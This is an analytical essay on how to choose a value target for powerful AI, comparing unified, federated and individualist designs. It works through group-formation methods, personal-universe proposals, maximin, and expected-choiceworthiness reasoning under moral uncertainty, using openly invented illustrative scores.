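Research on chatbots can show that one system can serve many sets of values. Laukkonen and colleagues describe Modular Pluralism, a design that connects a general model to small models that each represent a community. Engineers can add another community without retraining the general model. This is little evidence of whether communities with extremely powerful AI would remain at peace with one another. Laukkonen and colleagues also note that few institutional arrangements for alignment have been tested at scale.

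### Forming groups and their values together

A federated target also has to specify who belongs to which community. Using existing countries would be simple, but many people disagree with most of their compatriots. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that forms the groups and combines their members' values at the same time.

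Each participant has a table that rates how well each option serves each value, and weights for how much each value matters. In the paper's example, four friends are choosing between a private car and car sharing, and the values are power, tradition and safety. Each participant also has *confidence bounds*, which set how far they are willing to move from their own table and weights.

Participant *i*'s utility for a proposed group table is

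*u*ᵢ = −Σ [(*x* − *x*ᵢ) / (1 − ωᵢ)]²,

where *x* is a rating in the group's table, *x*ᵢ is the participant's own rating, and ωᵢ is the weight they give to the value in question. The sum covers every combination of option and value. The highest possible utility is zero, when the group's table is identical to the participant's own.

Dividing by 1 − ωᵢ makes people less flexible about values they care more about. Two of the friends give the private car 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. If the group's rating is one point away from theirs, the first friend's loss is 1/0.4² = 6.25 and the second's is 1/0.7² ≈ 2. A similar formula applies to the weights.

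The groups then form as follows:

1. The method links every pair of participants whose tables and weights are close enough for both of them.
2. Each participant moves a little towards those they are linked to, and a little back towards their own original values.
3. The method removes links between people who are now too far apart and adds links between people who are now close enough.
4. It repeats the last two steps, with a weaker and weaker pull back towards the original values, until everyone in each linked group has the same table and weights.

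The result maximises the total utility of each group's members, but some members may concede more than they agreed to. The third step compares people's current positions, not their original ones, so a series of small concessions could add up to more than someone's own bound allows.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on data from 876 participants in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The options were six policies, and the five values included cost-effectiveness and self-determination. They also applied the method to 36 countries in the 2017 European Values Study, using answers about religion, divorce and same-sex parents. They gave all participants the same bounds, based on the distances between pairs of participants.

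| Bound | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile of distances | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | 1 |

The eight Dutch groups wanted very different things. One group most favoured making the municipality a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country, which another group ranked last. One of the two European groups was more religious and consisted mainly of Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, while the other was mainly Western European.

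Most Dutch participants got an agreement closer to their own values with several groups than with an earlier method that produces one agreement for everybody. An egalitarian version of that earlier method kept everyone's utility for the tables between −12.33 and −8, but most people had lower utility than they did with several groups.

The improvement comes partly from how the paper measures utility, which is by closeness to a person's own values. Smaller groups therefore tend to do better, and 876 groups of one would all score perfectly. The measure leaves out the difficulties of separation. For example, eight groups with different energy policies would still have to share one landscape. The European test also treats each country as a single participant, which hides religious people in permissive countries and permissive people in religious ones.

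When the bounds are widest, everyone shares one set of values, as under a unified target. As the bounds narrow, communities separate, and if nobody will compromise at all, each person has their own set of values.

### A world for each person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) assumes that AI can learn each person's values, and proposes a way to avoid combining them. Each person would get a simulated universe, realistic enough to pass for the physical world, which an AI would keep adjusting to that person's extrapolated values. The owner could live there as a mind running on a computer, or remain biological while robots looked after their body. The universe would not have to be fair, and its owner could be a king, a slave or a villain. People who agreed on a set of values could share a universe, with the option of a "divorce".

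Yampolskiy says that this would be strictly better for everyone except people who want other people's values to be less well satisfied. This exception is too narrow. A mother may want her actual son to be happy, and a perfect imitation of him in her universe would not satisfy that wish. Someone who opposes torture may want no torture in anyone's universe. Yampolskiy suggests that people should probably forget that they are in a simulation, to protect their mental health. Forgetting might stop the mother from worrying, but it would not give her what she wants.

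Someone would still need to run the physical world. Yampolskiy gives this job to a superintelligence that acts as an "operating system", shares out resources and must deal with people who try to sabotage other universes. This single AI would have power over everybody, so it would need a value target of its own.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has a similar idea, but treats it as a lower bound on what a reasonable way of combining values would achieve. Each living person would get a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they wanted. The AI could create new people to live in these utopias, and people with similar wishes could share one.

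Wei Dai, who also writes about AI risk, made two objections in an exchange with Kosoy. One is that competition for status is a large part of most people's lives, and it's unclear how this would work in isolation. The other is that private utopias could waste nearly all of the future's potential value. Dai guessed that, for a utilitarian, they would be about halfway between a world of paperclips and a real utopia on a *logarithmic* scale. If the paperclips were worth 1 and the real utopia 10³⁰, private utopias would be worth about 10¹⁵, a million-billionth of the real utopia's value.

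Kosoy replied that hardly anyone is a utilitarian and that most people do not care much about what happens far away. If people did turn out to be utilitarians, combining their values would give a result that utilitarians liked. Dai answered that he does not know what his values are or should be, and wants a future that will not be a terrible disappointment whatever he decides after more thought. Kosoy's argument works better for people who are fairly sure of their values, but someone choosing a value target under deep uncertainty is closer to Dai's position.

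Kosoy also suggested a way to deal with people who want to control other people's lives. There would be two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the AI replaces each person's utility function *u*ᵢ with

*D*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *y*) = max over *x*′ of *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*),

where *x*ᵢ is that person's own experiences, *x*′ is everyone else's, and *y* is anything that nobody experiences directly. In other words, the AI bargains as if everyone else's experiences were already exactly what this person would like. If Bob wants heretics to suffer, the AI assumes for his purposes that they do, so he has no reason to bargain for it.

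The second round uses people's real preferences, but nobody has to accept less than they got from the first. This lets people trade. For example, if Alice and Bob each have something in their utopias that they hardly care about but the other hates, they can agree to remove both.

This would meet part of Cederborg's demand that each person have influence over any AI preferences that refer to them. But it depends on a clear division between one person's experiences and another's. Suppose Bob wants an experience that includes a detailed simulation of Alice suffering. If the simulation counts as part of his experience, he may get it in the first round, and Alice would then have to offer him something to stop it. Kosoy therefore also rules out simulating living people without their consent, but this rule does not protect newly created people.

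| Proposal | Who sets the values | Domain | Shared rules | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for utopia | Founders or members of each community | The community's affairs | No aggression, and freedom to leave | A minimal state |
| Polycentric alignment | Communities, users, companies and public bodies | The AI each of them uses or oversees | Basic safety rules and common protocols | Regulators, auditors and arbitrators |
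| Value agreements | Groups of people willing to converge | The group's own decisions | Not specified | Not specified |
| Personal universes | Each person | A simulated universe | No interference with other universes or the physical world | The AI that runs the physical world |
| Private utopias | Each living person | A private world | The terms of the bargain, and no simulated living people without consent | The AI that carries out the bargain |

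### Testing both families with the same questions

#### Children and dissenters

The right to leave a community is of little use to someone who doesn't know of any alternatives. Nozick agreed that children must learn about the alternatives, but did not say how. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* opposes compulsory schooling laws and argues that they would rarely be necessary, because communities have to trade for things like medical care. This gives them a strong reason to teach their children useful skills, and trade also brings news of the outside world. If some children are still neglected, the paper suggests that they could sue their parents or community leaders when they grow up.

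Powerful AI would weaken this argument. If a community's AI could supply all its food and medicine, the community would not need to trade or teach anyone a skill. The right to sue would not help people who never learned that they had missed anything.

Adult dissenters have a similar problem. A sufficiently persuasive AI could convince every member of a brutal community that its customs were right, and then nobody would ask to leave. Members who did want to leave would need somewhere to go and the means to get there.

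An individualist target deals better with adult dissenters, because nobody has to live by a community's values, but it does less for children. A newborn has no values that could shape a universe, so someone else has to choose its surroundings and decide when it gets a domain of its own. An isolated parent would have more control over a child than most communities allow.

#### Cruelty and newly created minds

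Yampolskiy mentions that the other inhabitants of a simulated universe could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences. If so, a tyrant there would harm nobody. But the simulation is supposed to be indistinguishable from reality, so its owner could not tell from behaviour whether the victims were conscious. Kosoy accepts that people might create others just to dominate them, and that this could be bad. Future people would count only as far as those now living cared about them.

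Communities, like individuals, could create minds in order to torment them, and could do so on a larger scale. Having several members might help, since one of them might object, but not if they had all joined for that purpose. A rule against this would have to apply inside every community and private domain, and someone would have to inspect these places, which would reduce the privacy that makes them attractive.

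#### Spillovers

Some spillovers are physical, such as smoke, floods and the loss of sunlight. Others come from people's beliefs about how outsiders should behave. Leibo and colleagues give the examples of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and indigenous communities that want developers to follow traditional rules about land. They think a stable society often has to manage such claims rather than simply reject them.

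Nozick's marriage example shows that people affected by a decision do not always have a right to take part in it. But the example is convincing because nearly everyone already agrees that the woman has the right to choose whom to marry. People do not agree in the same way about who owns the atmosphere, or whether a community may create conscious minds.

Simulated universes would avoid most physical spillovers, though they would still compete for energy and computers. They also wouldn't help people who object to what happens in other universes. A majority might be disgusted by gay sex even if it happened far away. Kosoy's first round of bargaining would ignore that objection, but it would also ignore objections to torturing newly created people if their suffering counted as part of someone else's experience. To treat the two objections differently, the shared rules would have to distinguish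 interference from concern for a victim.

#### Unequal shares

Federated and individualist targets both need a rule for dividing resources. A federation could divide them equally among communities, which would favour small ones, or in proportion to population, which would reward growth. It could also leave them where they are now. Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they got by just means. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he never specified which means are just, or how to correct past injustices. A federation that adopted his theory would still have to decide which present holdings to respect.

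Equal shares would not stay equal. In Nozick's best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asks how this could be unjust if the original shares were just and everyone paid willingly. If it is just, an individualist target could start with equal shares and still let a few people acquire most of the world.

Copying would make the problem worse. Yampolskiy suggests that copies of a person from different stages of life could each have a universe. Suppose one of 8 billion people with equal shares makes a billion copies of themselves, who all count as people. Together they would be entitled to about a ninth of everything. Denying copies a share would prevent this, but it might leave a billion conscious people with nothing.

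#### Conflict between communities or persons

A community that spends everything on growth and weapons could overtake neighbours that spend their resources on living well. The danger depends on whether future technology makes attack easier than defence. Yampolskiy advises against evolutionary competition between universes because it could cause conflicts between their superintelligences that even the superintelligence running the physical world could not resolve.

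Leibo and colleagues want strong institutions with power divided among them, so that no community can dominate the others. Dividing power makes a takeover harder, but it could also slow the institutions' response to an attack. A single enforcer could act faster, but would be more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

Nozick argues that a state with fewer functions is less tempting to seize, which is a good reason to keep the shared rules few. But an enforcer strong enough to restrain every community's AI would be very tempting to seize even if its only official job were to keep the peace.

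### How the families shade into one another

Each of these targets therefore needs a *shared layer*, meaning rules that apply to everyone and a way to enforce them. At a minimum, the rules must settle who counts, who gets what, and what nobody may do to anyone else. These are questions about values, so the shared layer is a small unified target. Its writers must still combine people's values, though on fewer questions.

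The three families differ in how much the shared layer covers and how large the groups beneath it are. A unified target that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people free would be hard to tell from an individualist one. People with private domains could form a federation by choosing to join together, and a federation that allowed communities of one would include private domains.

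A target therefore cannot be scored by its name alone. "Federated" could describe a world in which communities may do anything to their own members, or one in which they may decide only minor matters, such as public holidays. In the decision table, the federated and individualist targets include only the shared rules needed for dealings between communities or between persons, so they do not guarantee protection for people inside a community or for minds inside a private domain. The table's fourth option, the hybrid target, adds such protections to a federation.

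## Scoring each target under each moral view

The running example scores the three basic targets under four moral views:

- View A: there is one correct account of what is good, or one that people would converge on if they thought about it well enough.
- View B: value lies in shared ways of life.
- View C: value lies in each person living by their own lights.
- View D: most value concerns beings that have no say, such as animals, future people and digital minds.

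| | View A | View B | View C | View D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | 100 | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| **Federated** | 60 | 85 | 55 | 15 |
| **Individualist** | 20 | 50 | 95 | 20 |

The scores are invented and run from 0 to 100. The table makes the large assumption that a point is worth the same under every view. The hybrid target is added to the table later because it is meant to fix weaknesses in the plain federation.

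### Reasons for the scores

Under view A, Unified gets 100 because it would apply the correct account everywhere. Federated gets 60 because some communities would live by the correct account and others could learn from them, but the rest would keep their mistaken values. Individualist gets 20 because people might spend most of their shares on themselves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers weak evidence for this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year.

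The score of 20 might be too low, because groups with different values could trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought expects much smaller gains if both sides always want more resources and have different uses for them.

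Under view B, Federated gets 85 because communities could keep their languages, rituals and customs, although the common rules would restrict a few of these. Individualist gets 50. People could still form groups, but a custom like a shared day of rest is hard to keep up when anyone can ignore it. Unified gets 40 because many small traditions would disappear, although a single culture might bring people close together.

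Under view C, Individualist gets 95, losing a few points because children cannot yet set their own values. Federated gets 55, since people could choose and leave a community but would have to follow its rules while they lived there. Unified gets 25 because, as Forethought points out, a majority could ban things that matter little to the majority but a lot to a minority.

All three targets score badly under view D. Forethought argues that much past moral progress came from wronged groups protesting, striking and building movements. Chickens cannot do this, and people could design digital servants that never complain. Unified gets 30 because one rule could protect such beings everywhere, but only if people cared enough to want it. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, doubts that they would, even after their values were extrapolated. An AI whose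 values left these beings out could also spread suffering on an enormous scale, for example by stocking other planets with wild animals.

Under view D, Individualist scores 20 and Federated scores 15. Under Individualist, someone who cares about digital minds could use their own share of resources to shelter some, and could pay other people to treat theirs better. In a federation, the community controls more of the resources, and its AI would defend a custom that relied on animals or digital servants. The five-point difference is debatable.

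### Maximin on three versions of the table

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst score is highest. The mathematician Abraham Wald adapted it from John von Neumann's work on games. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes it as playing safe by treating nature as an opponent. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared criteria of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. Maximin needs no credences and uses only one number from each row, so it is easy to see how a change to the table affects the choice.

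With the four views, the worst scores are 25 for Unified, 15 for Federated and 20 for Individualist. Unified wins.

These scores assume that each target works as its designers hoped. A builder could instead lower the scores to allow for possible failure. If the process for combining people's values had a one-in-four chance of failing and producing nothing of value, Unified's score under view A would fall from 100 to 75. Helgeson describes this kind of change as moving uncertainty from the states to the consequences. But adjusting the scores this way requires a probability of failure, which may not be available under deep uncertainty. The alternative is to give the failure its own column.

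This column covers failure E, in which a small group captures the central process or the process misreads what people want. The misreading could have ordinary causes, and Forethought mentions that people may vote to show loyalty to their social group. Unified gets 0 because everything depends on the central process. Federated gets 40 and Individualist 45 because communities or individuals would still set most of the values, though the shared rules could go wrong in the same way. Federated scores slightly lower because a community can also misread its own members.

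Unified's worst score is now 0, so Individualist wins with 20.

The Federated and Individualist scores under view D are debatable. Moret mentions that people might create simulations full of suffering for entertainment or out of sadism. This would be easiest to hide in a private domain, since a community has more potential witnesses. If that matters more than the freedom to shelter and trade, the two scores should be swapped, which gives Federated 20 and Individualist 15 and makes Federated the winner.

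| Version of the table | Unified's worst | Federated's worst | Individualist's worst | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views A to D | 25 | 15 | 20 | Unified |
| Views A to D and failure E | 0 | 15 | 20 | Individualist |
| Views A to D and failure E, with the two scores swapped | 0 | 20 | 15 | Federated |

The same rule has now selected each of the three targets, after one added column and a five-point disagreement. Without failure E, the swap would have made no difference, because Unified would still have won with 25. The result can therefore depend on which states are listed, and whoever writes the list can favour a target without meaning to.

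Failure E, for example, is mainly a failure of unified targets. A fairer list might also include a war between communities in which Federated scores 0, and a war between individuals in which Individualist scores 0. But then every target's worst score would be 0, and maximin would rank them equally.

Failure E also fits awkwardly beside the moral views, because it is a fact about the world. Strictly, the table should have eight columns, showing each of the four moral views with and without the failure. Using a single column assumes that the failure is about equally bad under all four views. The states also should not depend on the option chosen, so the column has to mean that any central process would fail, whichever target used it. That independence is only approximate, because people have more reason to capture a process that controls more.

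### Which views to include and how finely to divide them

The columns are more useful if they separate moral views that differ on the targets themselves. Textbook categories are not much help, because two utilitarians could easily prefer different targets if they disagree about how people behave when left alone. Another way to choose the columns is to start with the theories people already use. *Accounting for Context* (2026) represents the variety of human moral judgements as credences in several ethical theories and adjusts those credences to the situation. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) sorts ethics into three broad theories.

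Helgeson describes a study of Boston's water supply that divided its states to suit the decision. The planners wanted the reservoirs to meet demand with 95% reliability, so the study divided the possible climates into those too dry for this and those wet enough. It is easier to judge the chances of two broad states than of hundreds of narrow ones, but "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a disaster. View D has the same problem, because a federation might treat future people well and digital minds terribly, and a single score of 15 would hide the difference.

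View A covers an even larger disagreement. Forethought points out that people who value pleasure and people who value satisfied preferences both want good health today. With much better technology, the first group might aim for a uniform bliss that leaves people with hardly any preferences, which the second group would consider a poor life. If humanity converged on the wrong account, a unified target would impose it everywhere. Unified might score 10 in a separate column for that possibility. Individualist would then win under maximin even without failure E, provided that it and Federated did no worse in the new column than under view A.

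Dividing a view can matter even when the scores stay the same. A common way to choose without credences is to give every state equal weight and take the average. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that splitting one state into two identical ones can reverse the result. In the running example, it can make any of the three targets win:

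| Columns, equally weighted | Unified | Federated | Individualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 48.75 | 53.75 | 46.25 |
| A counted twice | 59 | 55 | 41 |
| C counted twice | 44 | 54 | 56 |

Someone could defend counting C twice by saying that living by one's own lights can mean following either one's desires or one's considered judgement, but dividing A would be just as reasonable.

Gustafsson also proves that no plausible rule for choosing without probabilities can avoid this problem. Take two options, X and Y, and two states. X scores 2 and 1, and Y scores 1 and 2. Nothing favours either state, so X and Y are equally good. Now split the second state in two and add a third option, Z:

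| | State 1 | State 2, first half | State 2, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Y** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Z** | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If splitting a state makes no difference, and neither does adding an option, X and Y are still equally good. Y and Z are also equally good, because they differ only in which of two columns has the 1, so X and Z must be equally good. But Z scores at least as well as X in every column and better in one, so it dominates X. A rule unaffected by splitting must therefore violate one of the other principles.

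Duplicating a column doesn't change maximin's ranking, but maximin violates dominance. It ranks X and Z equally because both have a worst score of 1. It would also rank the unified target in the table equally with an otherwise identical one that scored 70 under view A instead of 100. Gustafsson considers treating two states as different whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but notes that this would probably increase the number of states enormously.

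Dividing a view does not change a credence-weighted average if its credence is divided too. Two copies of A with a credence of 0.1 each have the same effect as one with 0.2. But some other rules still depend on how views are divided, such as the rule of following whichever theory is most likely. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of someone with a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different theories that give priority to the worse off. Under the rule, this person should follow utilitarianism, even though the other 98 theories all recommend the opposite.

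### Views about acts and rights

Views A to D are all about how the world turns out, but some moral views are about what the builders may do. For example, someone might believe that it is always wrong to govern people by values they have not accepted, however well they would live as a result.

One way to enter this in the table is to give Unified a score of minus infinity. Maximin would then reject Unified because of a single column, even if hardly anyone found that view plausible. A second absolute view, that nobody may leave children without protection, might also give the other two targets minus infinity, and all three would then be tied.

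MacAskill and colleagues suggest that absolute prohibitions may be better understood as rankings. A person who thinks lying is always wrong would rank any lie below a failure to save lives, but there may be no fact about how much worse the lie is. This avoids infinite scores but leaves no numbers to put in the table. Suppose a rights-based view ranks Individualist first, Federated second and Unified third. Scores of 100, 50 and 0 fit that ranking as well as scores of 100, 99 and 98 do. Under maximin, adding the first set to views A to D would make Individualist win, while adding the second would leave Unified the winner.

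A view like this therefore needs a method that uses only rankings, such as some forms of voting. Alternatively, the builders could exclude from the table any target that violates rights, but that would give the view a veto.

### Incommensurable values

Even a view that does assess outcomes may not provide a single score. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The classic example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Suppose he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. If the options had been equally good, this would have settled the matter in favour of fighting. It probably would not have, which suggests that the options were incommensurable. Even if he knew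 exactly how both choices would turn out, he might still not know how to weigh them.

A weighted sum cannot represent this, since any two totals are either equal or one is higher. Listing the options that nothing else dominates does not help either. Wang observes that neither preventing the Holocaust nor having a piece of cake dominates the other, but choosing between them is not a hard choice.

Wang suggests using several sets of weights, all of them reasonable. If every set favours the same option, that option is better. If they disagree, the choice is hard. View B shows how this would work. Suppose that shared ways of life have value both for their variety and for the depth of the bonds within them. These scores are also invented:

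| | Variety | Depth | Total with equal weights | Total with 0.3 on variety and 0.7 on depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | 20 | 60 | 40 | 48 |
| **Federated** | 80 | 90 | 85 | 87 |
| **Individualist** | 70 | 30 | 50 | 42 |

The scores in the main table use equal weights. If both sets of weights are reasonable, Federated is still the best target under view B, but Unified and Individualist are incommensurable. They would remain so if Individualist's variety score were two points higher, because its totals would be 51 and 42.6, still above Unified under one set of weights and below it under the other. The choice under maximin stays the same, because none of these totals is any target's worst score.

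Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable. Wang imagines experts who agree on this, but the people affected by a value target may disagree. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that such choices become political when the people involved have different interests and unequal power, and that mathematics alone cannot settle them.

Incommensurability could also be much more widespread. MacAskill and colleagues describe a view on which one person's well-being cannot be compared with another's. Saving a hundred lives would then be no better than sparing somebody else a headache. That view's column in the table would be almost empty, since each target is better for some people and worse for others. MacAskill and colleagues find the view implausible but do not rule it out.

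They also give an example in which very different values do not prevent a sensible choice. Rebecca does not know whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of solitary study, or a life with almost as much pleasure as the first and almost as much study as the second, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. She should clearly choose the third. None of the three targets is that good a compromise. Federated comes closest under views A, B and C, with scores of 60, 85 and 55, but it has the lowest score under view D.

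## Choosing by expected value

The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness selects the option with the highest average score, after weighting each moral view by the credence in it. *Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. If *p*ⱼ is the credence in view *j*, and *c*ⱼ(*a*) is the score of option *a* under that view, the expected choiceworthiness of *a* is

EC(*a*) = Σ *p*ⱼ *c*ⱼ(*a*),

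where the sum covers all the views.

With a credence of 0.25 in each of views A to D, Federated has an expected value of 0.25 × (60 + 85 + 55 + 15) = 53.75. This is the equally weighted average from section 4, so Federated ranks first again. Maximin ranked Federated last on the same four columns because it uses only each option's lowest score, which for Federated is the 15 under view D.

### Doubt about values and doubt about facts

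Averages of this kind are the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty calls for the same treatment. They describe Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, a factual question, or about what makes something a person, a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, it could be worth her spending a lot to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems absurd. Someone unsure about view D could be in the same position, not knowing whether they doubt that digital minds would be conscious or that consciousness is what matters.

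One objection is that moral truths are not matters of chance. If utilitarianism is true, it is true in every possible world, so giving it a 30% probability may seem meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. That digit isn't a matter of chance either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

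The rule also accounts for how much is at stake. A simpler rule, choosing the option most likely to be best, would ignore the size of the gaps between options. With equal credences, it would select Unified, which is best under views A and D. But Unified beats Federated by 40 and 15 points under those views, and loses to it by 45 and 30 under the other two.

### Results with different credences

The scores are the same in each row of this table, and only the credences change:

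| Credences in A, B, C and D | Unified | Federated | Individualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 48.75 | **53.75** | 46.25 |
| 0.5, 0.15, 0.2, 0.15 | **65.5** | 56 | 39.5 |
| 0.15, 0.2, 0.5, 0.15 | 40 | 55.75 | **63.5** |

People who agreed about every score could therefore still want different targets. Unified overtakes Federated once the credence in view A passes a third, and Individualist overtakes Federated once the credence in view C passes about 0.37, if the other three views share the remaining credence equally in each case. I doubt anyone can judge their credence in a moral view precisely enough to tell 0.25 from 0.35.

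The plain average is neutral about risk. MacAskill and colleagues are open to a more cautious rule, such as one from the philosopher Lara Buchak, if people should also use that rule when they are uncertain about facts. In one version of Buchak's rule, an option's worst score counts in full, and each increase from one possible score to the next is multiplied by the square of the chance of scoring at least that high. With equal credences, Federated gets 15 + 40 × 0.75² + 5 × 0.5² + 25 × 0.25², or about 40. Unified gets about 34 and Individualist about 30, so Federated still wins with this amount of caution.

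### Comparing points across moral views

All these totals add points from different moral views, which assumes that a point is worth the same under each. It is hard to say what would make this true. A moral theory can imply that the difference in value between two options is twice the difference between two others, but it usually doesn't imply how either difference compares with one under a rival theory.

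MacAskill and colleagues show that something on which two theories agree can fail as a common unit for comparing them. Utilitarians count a benefit equally whoever receives it, while *prioritarians* give it more weight if the recipient is worse off. Both hold that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one life might seem a suitable unit.

Suppose a drug gives dying people nine more years, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1. For a 64-year-old, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54. If we treat the two theories' gains as equal in each case, one prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian points in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

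In the running example, the best option depends on the exchange rate between views. Suppose a point under view D is worth *k* points under any other view. With equal credences, the totals before dividing by four are 165 + 30*k* for Unified, 200 + 15*k* for Federated and 165 + 20*k* for Individualist. Unified overtakes Federated when *k* is more than about 2.3. Someone who expects trillions of digital minds to exist might think the stakes under view D are high enough to put *k* far above 2.3.

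MacAskill and colleagues believe that such comparisons often have true answers. They think degrees of choiceworthiness are real properties, like mass, so two versions of view D with different values of *k* are different theories. The builder still has to work out how much credence to give each version, using the usual methods of moral philosophy, such as intuitions about cases. A builder who thought *k* was equally likely to be 1 or 5 would use the average, 3, and choose Unified. Large values of *k* have a disproportionate effect on the average, since a 1% chance that *k* is 1,000 adds 10 to it.

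### Fanaticism

A very improbable view can therefore decide the choice if the stakes under it are large enough. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. Suppose *k* is a million and the builders' credence in view D is one in a million, with the rest divided equally among the other views. Federated is ahead of Unified by about 11.7 points on views A, B and C, but view D adds 15 points to Unified's side. The builders would choose Unified because of a view they think is almost certainly false. Their choice would also depend entirely on the scores under view D, which are among the most debatable in the table.

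Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives a less extreme case. A lottery winner can donate to a malaria charity or help close relatives. Donating scores 1,000 and helping relatives scores 10 under an impartial theory, but the scores are 40 and 60 under a theory that puts family first. With a credence of 0.4 in the impartial theory, donating has an expected value of 424, compared with 40 for helping relatives. Donating would have the higher expected value at any credence in the impartial theory above about 0.02.

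Makins points out that expected value reasoning leads to fanaticism because it lets high stakes outweigh low probability, and that the same feature makes it attractive in other cases. People wear seatbelts because a crash would be terrible, even though they do not expect one. It is hard to change the rule to avoid fanaticism without also losing its support for sensible precautions like this.

Infinite stakes cause a different problem, because the rule may give no answer. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the average score for lying is minus infinity. But he should also give some credence to a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Both options then have an average score of minus infinity. If he also gives some credence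 to theories on which each option is infinitely right, neither average is defined.

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that people might reasonably give such theories no credence, or an infinitely small one. MacAskill and colleagues think this is overconfident, because a credence of zero means that no evidence could ever change a person's mind, even hearing God say that lying is absolutely wrong.

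Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. Someone might give a tiny credence to the existence of an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and decision theorists have no wholly satisfactory answer to that either. The usual response is to put upper and lower limits on the scores, but this can make a decision depend oddly on facts about the past. The reply is a fair defence of treating moral and factual uncertainty alike. It is less reassuring to someone choosing a value target, because the number of minds that could exist in the future makes enormous stakes hard to avoid.

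### Rescaling the scores

Another way to limit the influence of large numbers is to put every view on the same scale, using the two methods that section 2 applied to people's preferences. Range normalisation makes each view's scores run from 0 to 1, and variance normalisation gives them equal variances. With equal credences, the results are:

| | A | B | C | D | Average after range normalisation | Average after variance normalisation |
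|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unified** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0.50** | **0.11** |
| **Federated** | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| **Individualist** | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.39 | −0.16 |

The middle columns show the scores after range normalisation. Unified now wins by either method, mainly because view D has become more influential. The original scores cover only 15 points under D, compared with 80 under A, so normalisation makes an original point under D count about 5.3 times (80/15) as much as one under A.

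The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation for moral theories and compared it to giving every voter an equal vote, however strongly they feel. Another philosopher, Andrew Sepielli, objected that it is arbitrary, because Lockhart could just as well have equalised the gap between the best option and the average one. It is also unclear why theories should have equal votes, since a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. If little is at stake under a theory, the numbers should reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where there is a fact about how the stakes compare. They recommend rescaling only where there is no such fact, because nobody can then say that rescaling makes a theory count for too much.

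Range normalisation can also produce fanaticism, because it depends only on the extremes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% sure of a bounded utilitarian theory, on which the worst possible act is to force 10 billion people to live in agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that treats every lie as one of the worst possible acts. If she normalises over all possible acts, the lie under the second theory counts as being as bad as the agony of 10 billion people under the first. She would then have to tell the truth even if her credence in the second theory were only one in a hundred million.

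Variance normalisation reduces this effect because it depends on all the scores. MacAskill and colleagues offer two arguments that it gives theories equal influence. The first starts from a theory that scores all options equally and so has no influence on any choice. A theory has more influence the further its scores are from that, and this distance is proportional to their standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variances. The second argument considers how much a slight rise in credence in a theory would improve the chosen option's expected score by that theory's own standards. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes this improvement the same for every theory, given complete uncertainty about how the rest of the credence is divided.

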